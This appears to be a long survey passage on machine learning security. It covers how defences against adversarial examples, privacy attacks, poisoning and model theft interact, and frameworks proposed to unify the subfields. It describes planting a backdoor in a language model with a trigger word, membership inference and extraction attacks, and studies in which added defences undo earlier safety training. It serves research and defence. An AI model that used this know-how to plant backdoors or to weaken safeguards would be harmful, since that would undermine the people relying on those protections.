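The citations show that the rule spread between subfields, often because the same people worked in both. Florian Tramèr led the study of thirteen defences and co-wrote the 2021 warning and the 2024 retest in privacy. Nicolas Papernot co-wrote the 2019 guide to robustness testing, the proof-of-learning paper and the critique of unlearning. But the citations only show that the critics knew the rule. They don't show whether the developers did, so they can't settle whether the division caused the mistakes.

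One privacy defence suggests that reading the other subfield's papers was not enough to avoid repeating its testing mistakes. MemGuard, published in 2019, used adversarial examples to protect against membership inference, so its developers knew at least some of the research on adversarial attacks. Aerni and colleagues list it among the defences that later researchers circumvented.

The best evidence that the division did harm is the delay in adopting better tests. Adaptive testing went from rare to nearly universal in robustness research within about three years. In privacy research, Aerni and colleagues still found weak and non-adaptive attacks in use in 2024, six years after the paper on gradient masking. The division doesn't account for all of that delay, because the strong attack that both Aerni and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues built on dates only from 2022. The division may therefore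 have delayed privacy and unlearning research by a few years, but it probably did not cause the original mistakes. It explains even less about saliency maps, which needed a different kind of test, or about proof-of-learning, whose designers included a specialist in attacks.

Researchers could check whether the division caused the repeated mistakes by collecting privacy and unlearning defences published since 2018 and retesting them all in the same way. If it did, defences whose developers cited the work on adaptive attacks should hold up better than the rest. The thirteen robustness defences are a reason to doubt this, since they failed even though nearly all of their developers had tried to test against adaptive attacks.

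## What happens when separately designed defences are put in one model?

Researchers usually test a defence only against the risk it is meant to reduce, but a model in use faces several risks at once. A hospital might want adversarial training against the clinic that edits laboratory values, DP-SGD to protect its patients' privacy, explanations for its doctors, and a watermark in case somebody copies the model. Each of these changes the model or what people can learn from it, so each can also raise or lower risks it wasn't designed to address. This side effect is called an *unintended interaction*.

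### Three defences with side effects

Liwei Song, Reza Shokri and Prateek Mittal showed in 2019 that adversarial training makes membership inference easier. Mądry and colleagues had given the method its standard form two years earlier. The training keeps the model's prediction steady in a small region around each record, but it can do this only for records in the training set. Duddu and colleagues explain that the model memorises altered copies of those records, which gives some of the records more influence on its behaviour.

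Suppose an attacker has a list of patients, half of whom are in the training set of a hospital's model, and guesses that a patient is in it whenever the model predicts that patient correctly. If an ordinary model is correct for all of its training patients and 95% of the others, the attacker guesses correctly (100 + 5)/2 = 52.5% of the time. Now suppose the hospital uses adversarial training, and the attacker runs an evasion attack on each record before guessing. If the model's predictions stay correct for 90% of the training patients and 50% of the others, the attacker guesses correctly (90 + 50)/2 = 70% of the time. Jamie Hayes has proved that a larger training set reduces this leak, while larger networks tend to make it worse.

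Adversarial training also helps attackers who want to reconstruct the training records themselves. The readable gradients that help interpretability researchers also produce better reconstructions.

Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick showed in 2021 that explanations can reveal membership too. Example-based explanations show the doctor records from the training set. Attributions reveal membership less directly. If a model turns its score into a probability p with a logistic curve, the slope of p for each laboratory value is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.0099 for a training patient with p = 0.99 and 0.09 for a similar new patient with p = 0.9. The new patient's attributions are therefore about nine times as large, and someone who saw only the explanations could tell the two patients apart. Counterfactuals show how far a record is from the decision boundary, which also tends to differ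 between training records and new ones. An attacker can also copy a model with fewer queries if it returns counterfactuals as well as predictions.

In the third case, one defence destroys another. Sebastian Szyller and N. Asokan reported in 2023 that adversarial training erased both a model watermark, which identifies a copied model, and a data watermark, which shows whether somebody trained on a protected dataset. DP-SGD erased only the model watermark. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024), Duddu, Zhang and Asokan attribute the difference to the data watermark's marked records, which resembled ordinary ones, while DP-SGD mainly suppresses unusual records. A hospital that added adversarial training to a watermarked model could therefore lose its proof of ownership without anyone attacking the model. *Dataset inference*, which adds no watermark and recognises a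 stolen model by how it responds to the owner's training data, worked alongside both adversarial training and DP-SGD.

### Does DP-SGD stop other attacks?

DP-SGD limits the influence of every training record. The evidence is mixed on whether this also protects the model against poisoned records, and on whether it makes the model harder to fool in general.

Duddu and colleagues cite work showing that private training helps attackers who use adversarial examples, because it leaves records closer to the decision boundary and makes the loss less smooth. Some private networks appeared robust because of gradient masking, but attacks that needed no gradients still fooled them. But a 2023 study by Bu and Zhang found that private training can produce robust networks if the engineers choose its settings well. Nobody has yet established the conditions under which this happens.

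Differential privacy should in theory help against poisoning, because group privacy limits the effect of changing a few records. Experimental results have been less consistent. One study attributed the benefit to gradient clipping alone, at settings too loose to guarantee any privacy. Another found that private models could be more vulnerable than undefended ones.

Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, tested this on a language model with three billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B. They trained it to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and planted a backdoor by inserting the meaningless word "cf" into some of the 67,349 training records and giving those records a fixed label. The table shows how often the trigger then produced that label:

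| Poisoned records | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD almost eliminated the backdoor when the attacker poisoned 67 records but had almost no effect when the attacker poisoned 3,367. Testing only one of these amounts would have led to the wrong general conclusion. DP-SGD also reduced ordinary accuracy by up to 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1.

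Waheed and colleagues attribute this pattern to group privacy, but that guarantee is too weak to explain the success against 67 records. At ε = 1, it allows a change of 67 records to multiply the probability of a result by up to e^67, a number with 30 digits. The protection must come from how DP-SGD works in practice. It was nearly as strong at ε = 8 as at ε = 1, which fits the earlier suggestion that clipping matters more than noise.

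ONION, a defence intended for this attack, was more dependable. It deletes words that a language model flags as out of place, and it kept the attack's success rate between about 7% and 8% at every level of poisoning, but lowered accuracy by roughly two points.

### Overfitting and memorisation as common causes

Duddu and colleagues looked for an explanation that would cover all such results. They propose two underlying causes, *overfitting* and *memorisation*. A model overfits if it is more accurate on its training records than on new ones. Memorisation concerns a single record i:

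$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

Suppose the hospital trains its model many times. If 90% of the models trained with an unusual patient's record predict that patient correctly, compared with 30% of those trained without it, the record's memorisation is the difference, 0.6. The two causes can occur separately, since a model may memorise a few unusual patients and still be as accurate on new patients as on those in its training data.

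A defence can increase, reduce or depend on either cause, and so can an attack. The researchers break the causes down into eight factors:

- the size of the training set
- how many of its classes are rare
- the number of input attributes
- how far the model relies on stable attributes, which remain predictive when the population changes
- the smoothness of the loss
- how differently the model behaves on different records, groups of people or datasets, or from other models
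- the distance of training records from the decision boundary
- the size of the network

An upward arrow next to a factor means that a defence's effectiveness rises with that factor, and a downward arrow means that one rises as the other falls. Arrows for each risk show in the same way how the risk changes with the factor. When a defence and a risk share a factor, matching arrows suggest that the defence increases the risk, and opposite arrows suggest that it reduces it.

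Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors:

| Shared factor | Adversarial training | Membership inference | Suggested effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | ↑ | ↓ | Falls |
| Number of rare classes | ↓ | ↑ | Falls |
| Reliance on stable attributes | ↑ | ↓ | Falls |
| Distance from the boundary | ↑ | ↓ | Falls |
| Different behaviour on training and new records | ↑ | ↑ | Rises |
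| Size of the network | ↑ | ↑ | Rises |

A majority vote among the factors would give the wrong answer. When factors conflict, the rule is to follow the dominant one, and identifying it takes expert judgement. Here the dominant factor is the difference between the model's behaviour on training records and on new ones, because membership inference exploits it directly. The risk should therefore rise, as Song and colleagues found. But the upward arrow linking this factor to adversarial training comes from their study, so the agreement does not test the rule.

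Predictions about pairs that nobody had studied are a better test, and Duddu and colleagues made two. They predicted that training a model to treat groups equally would make it harder to reconstruct people's data from the model's outputs, because the outputs would differ less between groups. They tested this with a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 from census records with ten attributes. The attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, but the model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.0%. They also expected the benefit to disappear with more attributes, and it did at 20 and 30 attributes.

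The second prediction was that explanations would reveal the make-up of the training data. An attacker who saw only explanations tried to tell whether women made up 50% or 10% of the training records. With 15 attributes, the attacker was right between 65% and 81% of the time, depending on the type of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing. With 35 attributes, the range was 50% to 60%. Explanations therefore contain this information, but releasing them may not add to the risk, because the attacker might learn as much from the model's ordinary predictions.

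Two correct predictions are encouraging but could easily be luck, because each had only two likely outcomes. The researchers also chose these pairs because they already had the software for them.

### The pairs nobody had tested

The survey covers seven defences and eight risks, which makes 56 pairs. Duddu and colleagues list 14 as unexplored, including the two they went on to test:

| Defence | Risks with no earlier study |
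|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Inferring a person's hidden attributes |
| Removing outliers from the data | Model theft; reconstructing records; inferring the make-up of the data |
| Watermarking | Evasion |
| Fingerprinting, such as dataset inference | Poisoning; reconstructing records; inferring hidden attributes; inferring the make-up of the data; discrimination |
| Differential privacy | Model theft |
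| Training for equal treatment of groups | Model theft; reconstructing records |
| Explanations | Inferring the make-up of the data |

The true number is arguably 18, because the survey found no direct experiments for watermarking and four privacy risks. It relied instead on studies of poisoning, which plants records much as watermarking does.

The researchers also acknowledge exceptions among the 42 pairs they count as explored. For eight of these, including differential privacy and poisoning, the defence and the risk share too few important factors to give a confident answer. Explanations and evasion share none. For two others, the effects of adversarial training and differential privacy on discrimination, the only shared factor concerns rare classes, which need not correspond to minority groups. The rule therefore does not settle about a quarter of the known cases. The framework also describes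 correlations, some of them unexplained. For instance, overfitting seems to make it harder to infer the make-up of the training data.

Amulet, the software library that Waheed and colleagues used for their backdoor experiment, makes it easier to test the remaining pairs. It includes attacks, defences and measures for all eight risks in a common format, so a researcher can train a model with one defence and then test it against an unrelated attack. Waheed and colleagues reviewed 11 existing libraries and found that none covered security, privacy and fairness together or allowed this kind of test. The libraries were divided in much the same way as the subfields, with one specialising in attacks on security, for example, and another in differential privacy.

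Two of the first experiments with Amulet covered pairs from the list of 14. In the first, adversarial training changed an attacker's success at inferring race or sex from census data by only about two percentage points. On photographs of faces, success at inferring race rose from 67% to 72% at one setting, but the estimates were imprecise and the training had failed to make that model very robust. The arrow rule had suggested that the risk of such inference would fall, although its designers warned that a factor whose direction they didn't know would probably determine the result. In the second experiment, removing up to 40% of the training records as outliers made the models less accurate but had little effect on how closely a thief could copy them.

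A third experiment examined how adversarial training interacts with model theft, on which there was little earlier evidence. Stolen copies often agreed more closely with the original when the original was more robust, but on the harder image datasets much of that agreement was shared mistakes. Waheed and colleagues conclude that the strength and even the direction of an interaction depend on the dataset, the model and the settings, so engineers have to measure it for their own system.

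### Predicting whether two defences can work together

Anyone combining two defences needs to know whether each will still be effective. Testing every combination takes a lot of work. A simpler rule is to combine defences only if they operate at different stages: before, during or after training. This rule fails in the case of the erased watermark, where the owner plants the watermark before training and adversarial training then removes it.

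Duddu and colleagues propose a method called Def\Con, which uses two tests for conflict:

1. If the defences operate at different stages, does the first rely on a weakness that the second removes?
2. If they operate at the same stage, does the second change the whole model or dataset and so override the first?

A backdoor watermark combined with fine-tuning on clean data fails the first test, because the watermark relies on a backdoor and fine-tuning is meant to remove backdoors. In an experiment with pictures of clothing, the watermarked model gave the owner's chosen answer 99.9% of the time before fine-tuning and 10.2% afterwards, about the same rate as a model that never had a watermark. Adding an explanation after training passes both tests, because the explanation changes neither the data nor the model.

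The researchers scored each method by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that it recognises. On eight pairs from earlier work, Def\Con recognised four of the five compatible pairs and all three conflicts, for a score of 90%. The simple rule recognised four of the compatible pairs but none of the conflicts, for a score of 40%. Declaring every pair compatible would score 50%. The 90% figure is probably an overestimate, since the researchers had refined Def\Con using earlier work of this kind.

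The researchers then tested 30 new pairs of defences on pictures of clothing and faces. They counted a pair as conflicting if either defence did worse than it did alone on either dataset. Def\Con recognised all 22 compatible pairs and five of the eight conflicting ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, was 81%, compared with 36% for the simple rule. One of the three conflicts it missed disappeared when the researchers adjusted the settings, which raised its score to 86%. The same correction would raise the simple rule's score to 37%.

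The two conflicts it still missed came from side effects that neither test covers. In one, the researchers combined adversarial training with pruning, which removes parameters to disable backdoors. Compared with adversarial training alone, the combination lowered accuracy under attack from 76.6% to 46.0% for the clothing pictures and from 37.4% to zero for the faces. The researchers suspect pruning removed parameters the model needed to resist adversarial examples.

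The successes are also narrower than they look from the scores. All five new conflicts that Def\Con recognised involved a backdoor watermark and a defence against backdoors. The second test never predicted a conflict among these 30 combinations, because the researchers set aside the ten pairs in which both defences operate during training. One of the ten was adversarial training with DP-SGD, the main defences of two of the four subfields. Amulet can't yet combine two training-time defences either.

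Overlapping teams produced Def\Con, Amulet, the framework and the watermark study. Six of the eight known combinations come from Szyller and Asokan's study alone, so confirmation by other groups would be valuable.

### Language models

A company that releases a language model may also add defences one after another, as new problems or legal demands arise. A team led by Xiangtao Meng has run two large studies of the consequences.

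In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) compared 32 defended language models with their undefended versions. They made 18 of the defended models themselves and used another 14 released by the defences' developers. They measured nine risks related to safety, fairness and privacy, such as how often a model helped with illegal acts, agreed with stereotypes or gave out email addresses. In 166 comparisons of risks that the defence did not target, the risk rose significantly in 83 and fell significantly in 45, and the other 38 were inconclusive.

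The balance between increases and decreases depended on where the models came from. Among the team's own models, increases outnumbered decreases by only 42 to 37. Among the released models the count was 41 to 8, but these differed in many other ways. The significance tests also compared repeated answers from the same two models, so they show that those models differ, but not that the defence would have the same effect if someone trained the model again.

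Any further training can change a model's behaviour, so in four cases where a defence had increased another risk, Meng and colleagues also gave the undefended models a similar amount of training on school mathematics problems. The mathematics training reduced that risk in two cases and raised it by 10.1% and 19.9% in the other two, where the defences had raised it by 35.7% and 56.3%. Ordinary training might therefore account for about a third of the increase in those two cases.

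The choice of test could hide a side effect. After safety training by unlearning, a version of the Mistral model answered direct requests for private information no more often than before. But an extraction attack, which prompts the model to complete phrases such as "the email address of", recovered 60% more addresses.

The second study, *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), applied pairs of defences to the same model, one after the other. It used six models with between one and eight billion parameters, and two defences each for safety, privacy and fairness. Testing every pair with different aims, in both orders, on each model gave 144 combinations. The study counted a conflict if the second defence reduced the risk it targeted but the risk targeted by the first went back up. This happened in 57 combinations, or 40%.

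They also calculated how much of the first defence's benefit the second one undid. If S is the first defence's risk, and M₀, M₁ and M₂ are the model before any defence, after the first and after the second, this share is

$$\frac{S(M_2) - S(M_1)}{S(M_0) - S(M_1)}$$

In the smallest Llama model, for example, safety training reduced the share of harmful replies from about 65% to 46.7%. Unlearning private data then raised it to 51.0%, which undid 23% of the improvement. In 26 conflicts, the second defence undid less than a tenth of the benefit, and some of these may be chance because each combination was trained only once. The other 31 are more worrying. In 12 of them, adversarial training undid between 19% and 72% of the benefit of a fairness defence, and this happened with both fairness defences in all six models.

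The order in which defences were applied mattered a great deal. Of the 48 combinations that began with each type of defence, conflicts occurred in 30 for fairness, 18 for safety and 9 for privacy. In the smallest Llama model, unlearning by a method called RMU undid 31% of the benefit of earlier safety training. When RMU came first, the same safety training slightly improved the privacy protection.

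Meng and colleagues propose that defences conflict when the second reverses changes that the first made inside the network. They identify a direction in the network's activity associated with a risk, for instance by comparing its activity on harmful and harmless requests. If the first defence moves the activity by −2 along this direction and the second moves it by +1, the second has reversed half of the first one's movement.

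Protection weakened in eight of the 11 combinations examined. In all eight, the second defence shifted the model's internal activity in the opposite direction from the first, while in the other three both defences shifted it in the same direction. The size of the reversal matched the loss of protection less closely. In one conflict, the second defence reversed only 5% of the first's shift but undid 70% of its protection. In another, it more than reversed the shift but undid less than 5% of the protection.

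The researchers got stronger evidence by adding a penalty to the second defence's training for any movement against the first. In six combinations that had conflicted, the first defence's protection no longer weakened, and the second kept at least 97% of its benefit. The 2025 study had proposed a related cause, individual neurons that affect two risks in opposite ways. In five selected cases, freezing those neurons' parameters during training offset 35% to 196% of the unwanted increase in risk. Both remedies worked in small, hand-picked samples, so it is not known how many conflicts have these causes.

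### Avoidable conflicts and unavoidable trade-offs

The penalty shows that some conflicts can be avoided if whoever adds the second defence knows about the first. Some conflicts between watermarks and adversarial training can be avoided in the same way. A watermark made from adversarial examples can survive adversarial training if its changes are larger than those the training covers. Owners can also choose a method that marks some of the model's answers after training, so that a thief who trains a copy on those answers copies the mark too. Duddu and colleagues combined this method with adversarial training on the clothing pictures, and both defences remained fully effective.

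Other conflicts follow from what the defences are for. If an explanation shows a training record, that record is no longer secret. An owner who wants every backdoor removed has to use a watermark that isn't a backdoor.

The clearest unavoidable trade-off is between differential privacy and perfect fairness. Cummings and colleagues proved in 2019 that no useful yes-or-no classifier can have both. Under pure differential privacy, changing one record can never reduce a positive probability to zero. Changing the records one at a time shows that training could produce the same models from every dataset of the same size. To guarantee perfect fairness, each of those models must be fair to every possible population, which is true only of a model that gives everyone the same answer. The proof does not rule out approximate fairness, and several private training methods reduce the differences between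 groups while keeping the model useful.

It is unclear whether adversarial training and DP-SGD are fundamentally incompatible. A 2022 study by Hayes and colleagues found that models trained to be both robust and private did worse on new data. Other researchers have combined the two methods and kept the privacy guarantee, in some cases by first training on public data. Duddu and colleagues point out that a failed search for good settings does not prove that none exist. Proving that two defences are fundamentally incompatible would take a theoretical analysis, which they leave to future work.

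## What plans for unifying the work have been proposed?

Analysing pairs of defences resolves one conflict at a time. Overfitting and memorisation may explain several conflicts, and the equivalence of private and robust estimation connects two subfields, but only for one kind of task. Since 2016, some researchers have proposed broader frameworks to cover most work on machine learning security, and others have founded institutions for the same purpose.

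### A common threat model

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues called the research fragmented across machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation, and said that few people had tried to give these communities a shared vocabulary. They proposed to build one from the threat model, describing every attack by where in the system it happens, what the attacker can do, and what the attacker wants.

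The *attack surface* is every point where someone could interfere, and it extends well beyond the model. At the hospital, an instrument measures a blood sample, software writes the result into the patient's record, the model computes a score, and a clerk books the follow-up visit. A dishonest clinic could tamper with any of these steps. Attackers also differ in what they can do during training. The weakest can only read some of the training data, stronger ones can add or change records, and the strongest can alter the training program.

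Papernot and colleagues classified attackers' goals using the classical list from computer security (confidentiality, integrity and availability) and added privacy. Stealing the model violates its confidentiality, and finding out who was in the training data violates the patients' privacy. A clinic that pushes a patient's score over the threshold attacks integrity. Someone who makes the scores so erratic that doctors stop using them attacks availability. This scheme let them put membership inference and adversarial examples in the same table, sorted by how much the attacker has to know.

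They also gave the attacks a common mathematical description. Learning theory assumes that a model will be used on data from the same distribution it was trained on. Poisoning changes the training distribution, and evasion changes the distribution the model is used on afterwards. They used this description to prove what they call a "no free lunch" result.

Suppose the hospital restricts itself to one type of model, such as linear ones, and the best model of that type has an average loss of L on ordinary patients. An attack is *α-effective* if even the best model of that type for the altered records has a loss of L + α on them. Retraining on altered records therefore cannot remove the extra loss. If an attacker is present with probability q, the expected loss of any model of this type is at least

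$$(1-q)\,L + q\,(L+\alpha) = L + q\alpha$$

When the loss is the share of patients the model gets wrong, an L of 10%, an α of 30 percentage points and a q of 0.2 give the hospital an expected error rate of at least 16%. Choosing at random among several models of the same type doesn't help, because their average loss can't be lower than the loss of the best one.

A second theorem shows that if a more flexible type of model lowers the best achievable loss by β on every distribution, some model of that type has an expected loss below L + qα − β. With a β of 4 points, the hospital could get its expected loss below 12%. This assumes that the attack was designed for the simpler type. An effective attack on the flexible models would cancel the gain.

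Both theorems also assume that the hospital has enough data to find the best model of each type. Flexible models need more data, and with too little they overfit. Papernot and colleagues therefore attribute the tension between accuracy and robustness to limited data and limited models. They reject the idea that the two are opposed in principle, since nobody could fool a model that was right about every possible input.

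The lower bound follows in one line from the definition of an effective attack, so the harder question is when such attacks exist. Papernot and colleagues leave that open, though they argue that effective attacks are probably common. Their theorems cover only evasion. For privacy, they cite a similar result by other researchers, and they discuss explanations in about a paragraph. A scheme organised around attackers has no obvious place for properties that can fail without an attacker, such as the requirement that a worse kidney value never lowers a patient's score.

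The scheme's vocabulary has lasted better than its theorems, but researchers can agree on a framework without using what is in it. The 2016 paper already warned that an attacker can get past masked gradients by attacking a substitute model. Seven of the nine defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined in 2018 still relied on masked gradients.

### Principles from older computer security

Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, looked for common ground in ten design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out for secure computer systems in the 1970s. Researchers can use these principles to apply the same test to work from different subfields. *Open design*, for example, means that a defence should not depend on keeping its workings secret. Differential privacy meets this standard because its guarantee holds whatever the attacker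 knows, but gradient masking does not.

Two other principles connect interpretability with robustness. *Fail-safe defaults* means that a system should refuse a request unless it has a reason to grant it, and *psychological acceptability* means that people must be able to use a protection correctly without effort. Papernot's example is Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a method that finds the training records that a network represents most similarly to a new record. If the twenty most similar patients all returned to hospital, the doctor has an explanation for a high score. If only half did, the hospital can withhold the score, which may also stop an adversarial example. A privacy researcher would worry about this method, however, because it looks up training records, and showing them to the doctor would expose them.

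More broadly, Papernot hoped for a definition that would do for security what differential privacy did for privacy. It would have to be precise, make no assumptions about the attacker's methods, and be compatible with making good predictions. The PATE method shows how compatible privacy and good predictions can be. Suppose the hospital divides its 10,000 records among 100 models, which vote on each new patient. One patient's record can change only one vote. If 95 models agree, changing that record leaves at least 94 in agreement, so the answer reveals almost nothing about the patient and is also likely to be right. Papernot and co-workers found that releasing answers only when agreement was high improved both privacy and accuracy.

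Informally, the security requirement is that the model should do its task correctly and do nothing else, but Papernot did not know how to make this precise. It was unclear whether the guarantee should concern the data, the training algorithm or both, and whether it should cover attacks during and after training together. Researchers had also defined permitted changes to inputs mostly for images, by limiting how much pixel values can differ from the original, and such limits make little sense for other kinds of data. The certificates of robustness developed since then mostly keep such limits and guarantee much less than Papernot asked for.

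The older principles may also fit machine learning imperfectly. Papernot points out that combining different models can make predictions more secure, whereas running different operating systems tends to make a computer network harder to protect.

### Formal methods as a common language

Jeannette Wing proposed that researchers write every kind of trustworthiness as a statement to be proved. Wing had directed funding for computing research at the US National Science Foundation. In conventional formal methods, engineers prove that a program satisfies a property, given some assumptions about its surroundings, such as the operating system. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing replaces the surroundings with assumptions about data:

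$$D,\ M \models P$$

Here M is the trained model, P is a property such as robustness, fairness or privacy, and D is a description of the data, including data the model has not yet seen. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", so the whole line means that M has property P as long as the data fit D.

Suppose the hospital can provide follow-up visits for at most 30% of its patients. Its model flags 20% of patients under 65 and 35% of older ones. The hospital might define D as every population in which 40% to 60% of patients are 65 or over and the model flags the same share of each age group as before. The share flagged rises with the share of older patients, so the hospital only needs to check the population with the most older patients, where the model flags 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 35% = 29%. The property therefore holds for every population in D. If a nursing home opened nearby and 80% of patients were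 older, the model would flag 32%, but the proof would still be correct because D does not cover that case.

Most proofs about neural networks have covered a set of inputs, such as all records within a certain distance of one patient's. Wing's formula also covers sets of distributions. Statements about fairness or average accuracy need this because they concern whole populations. The formula makes the assumptions about data explicit, so others can dispute them.

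Those assumptions have to be right, and they may be the same ones engineers used to build the model. Wing acknowledges that this looks circular and suggests two solutions. Engineers could check D separately with statistical tests, or start with a description simple enough to inspect by hand and refine it when a proof fails.

Some properties may not fit the formula. Wing says researchers have yet to formalise transparency and ethics and may never be able to, and concludes that verification "will be limited to what can be formalized". This is a serious gap in a plan to unify all four subfields, because interpretability has the least agreement about what success means. The proofs about toy transformers formalise one part of interpretability, using bounds on performance that improve with a better explanation. Even robustness depends on the task. Wing observes that a model that finds cars on a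 road should ignore a dent in a car door, but one that inspects new cars at a factory should not.

Differential privacy raises another difficulty because it is a property of a randomised training procedure, not of a single trained model. To state it in Wing's form, M has to stand for the training program. A proof about that program and a proof about the finished model may use the same notation, but combining them into one guarantee takes further work.

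When Wing wrote, several tools could already prove properties of programs or models. ReluVal checked robustness, FairSquare checked fairness, and LightDP checked the privacy budgets of programs. Wing notes that each handled only one property and that applying the techniques to industrial systems was still difficult. Wing hoped for a common logic like *temporal logic*, in which engineers can state both that a program never does something bad and that it eventually does something good. Debmalya Mandal, Wing and colleagues came closer to joint guarantees by adapting a learning algorithm to find a classifier that stays fair across a class of distributions.

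### Claims that outsiders can check

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) starts from what the public needs to know about AI developers. It has 59 authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. Many developers had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the developers followed them. The paper calls for developers to make *verifiable claims*, which it defines as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. "Verify" has a looser meaning here than in formal verification, because the evidence seldom amounts to proof.

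The subfields become sources of evidence for such claims. Suppose a hospital is buying a model that predicts readmissions. The vendor claims that the model protects the privacy of the patients whose data it was trained on, that small measurement errors don't change its decisions, and that it treats men and women alike. A proof of differential privacy would support the privacy claim. Formal verification might support the claim about measurement errors, at least for a small model. Interpretability tools could help an auditor look for signs that the model uses a patient's sex, and people hired to attack the model could look for faults that nobody thought to cover in the claims. If the model runs on a cloud company's computers, secure hardware can sign a statement of which software is running, so the hospital knows it is getting the model it tested.

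Privacy techniques can also help with auditing. A vendor may refuse to hand over a valuable model, as may a hospital its records. Encrypted computation lets the model process the records while they stay encrypted, so neither side has to reveal its secrets to the other. Brundage and colleagues suggest that this could let auditors examine sensitive models more securely, although it takes more computing power and communication.

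This kind of arrangement also exposes conflicts between defences. All the vendor's claims are about the model on sale, so the vendor can't support its privacy claim with tests of one version and its robustness claim with tests of another. Published defences usually don't have to meet this requirement.

The plan made ten recommendations. Four concern institutions, including outside audits and rewards for people who report faults. Three concern software, including interpretability research aimed at auditing and common standards for privacy tools, and three concern hardware. Brundage and colleagues relied on the subfields to supply the evidence and did not propose new technical methods. In their assessment, as of 2020, adversarial training was the only defence against adversarial examples that had withstood years of attacks, robustness certificates covered a limited range of inputs, and formal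 verification of machine learning was "in its infancy".

They concede that some important claims can't be verified, and that evidence can mislead the people it is meant to reassure. A non-expert who hears that a system keeps data private may have a definition in mind other than differential privacy. A clear explanation of a model may be wrong and lead people to trust the model more than they should. They propose more research into testing whether explanations are faithful, and considering who is able to scrutinise each kind of evidence. Neither step requires the researchers who supply the evidence to work together, so the plan could succeed even if the subfields stayed as separate as they are now, provided that auditors understood all of them.

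### Stability and causes

A more recent proposal tries to explain why the goals conflict. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, define each goal as *invariance*, which means that the model's behaviour stays the same when something else changes. They illustrate this with a simulation of hospital readmission. The table compares their definitions with what they measured:

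| Goal | What may change without affecting the model's behaviour | What the simulation measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | A protected attribute, such as age | How much predictions depend on insurance type, a stand-in for age |
| Privacy | One person's record in the training data | Whether an attacker can work out a patient's insurance type |
| Robustness | The population or surroundings | Quality of predictions at a hospital left out of training |
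| Explainability | Irrelevant inputs; relevant ones should have predictable effects | Share of the variation in predictions that comes from permitted inputs |

Training a model only for accuracy works against all of these, because the model will use any pattern that helps, including patterns that disappear when conditions change. Engineers usually respond by weakening many patterns at once, for instance by adding noise to every input, which also removes useful information. Binkyte and colleagues argue that engineers should instead find out which patterns reflect causes. A *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, can show which influences to block and which to keep.

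Their simulation has 6,000 artificial patients at three hospitals. Age affects a patient's laboratory results, which in turn affect readmission, and the model is allowed to use this route. Age also affects readmission directly and through insurance type, and the researchers class both routes as unfair. Each hospital has policies that change how many patients return. Each also has a measurement artefact, such as a difference in how its equipment records images, that has no effect on anyone's health.

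The artefact shows how a pattern that holds at two hospitals can fail at a third. In the simulation's equations, the first hospital's policies add 0.2 to a patient's readmission score and its artefact averages 0. The second hospital's policies add 0.8 and its artefact averages 1.5. A model trained on these two could learn that a higher artefact value means more readmissions. At the third hospital the artefact averages 3, and a straight line through the first two points would predict an addition of 1.4, but that hospital's policies lower the score by 0.3. Someone with the causal graph would know from the start to leave the artefact out.

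Binkyte and colleagues compared five ways of training the model:

- **No intervention:** a standard model that uses age, laboratory results, insurance type and the artefact.
- **Privacy noise:** the same model, with random noise added to every input.
- **Fairness penalty:** a model that doesn't see age and is penalised if its average prediction differs between age groups.
- **Partial causal knowledge:** a model trained on more hospitals, including artificial ones, and on copies of patients whose insurance type has been redrawn as if they belonged to the other age group.
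- **Full causal graph:** a model that uses only the laboratory results and the identity of the hospital.

The model based on the full graph did best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability, and the one with partial causal knowledge did best at the unfamiliar hospital. Adding noise to everything lowered accuracy, and the attacker could still infer insurance type from its correlation with laboratory results. The fairness penalty almost stopped the model from using insurance type. But it treated the unfair and legitimate influences of age alike, so it also suppressed the influence of the laboratory results, and much of what remained in the predictions came from the artefact.

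The comparison favours the causal methods in several ways, most of which Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge. They invented the equations, used a single set of numbers in them, and gave the best model the correct graph. That model was bound to score 100% on explainability because it had only the permitted inputs. It was also the only model given the patient's hospital directly as an input, which may explain some of its lead in accuracy. Binkyte and colleagues reply that the graph is what shows that the hospital is worth including. Fairness and privacy both depended on insurance type, so removing that input improved both, and the simulation never tested a real conflict between them.

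The privacy measure is a particular problem for the theory. Binkyte and colleagues define privacy as stability when one training record changes, the idea behind differential privacy, but they measured whether predictions reveal a patient's insurance type. They acknowledge that formal differential privacy would probably do better against other attacks, such as membership inference. As evidence that causal models can help there too, they cite Shruti Tople and colleagues, who found in 2020 that such models resist membership inference better and need less noise for the same protection.

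The graph is seldom known in practice, and engineers working from a wrong one would block the wrong influences. Binkyte and colleagues answer that partial knowledge can be enough, and their second-best method is an encouraging sign. They also cite a finding that one well-known method of learning stable patterns without a graph fails when trained on too few environments. In large language models, superposition makes it harder to intervene on a single concept. Binkyte and colleagues accept that some conflicts will remain, because people can agree that age causes illness and still disagree about whether a decision should depend on age.

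The proposal covers less of machine learning security than its general language suggests. It omits formal verification, and robustness here means coping with a new hospital, not with a clinic that edits records on purpose. An attacker can also falsify the record of a true cause, so knowing that kidney disease leads to readmission doesn't protect the hospital from a forged kidney result.

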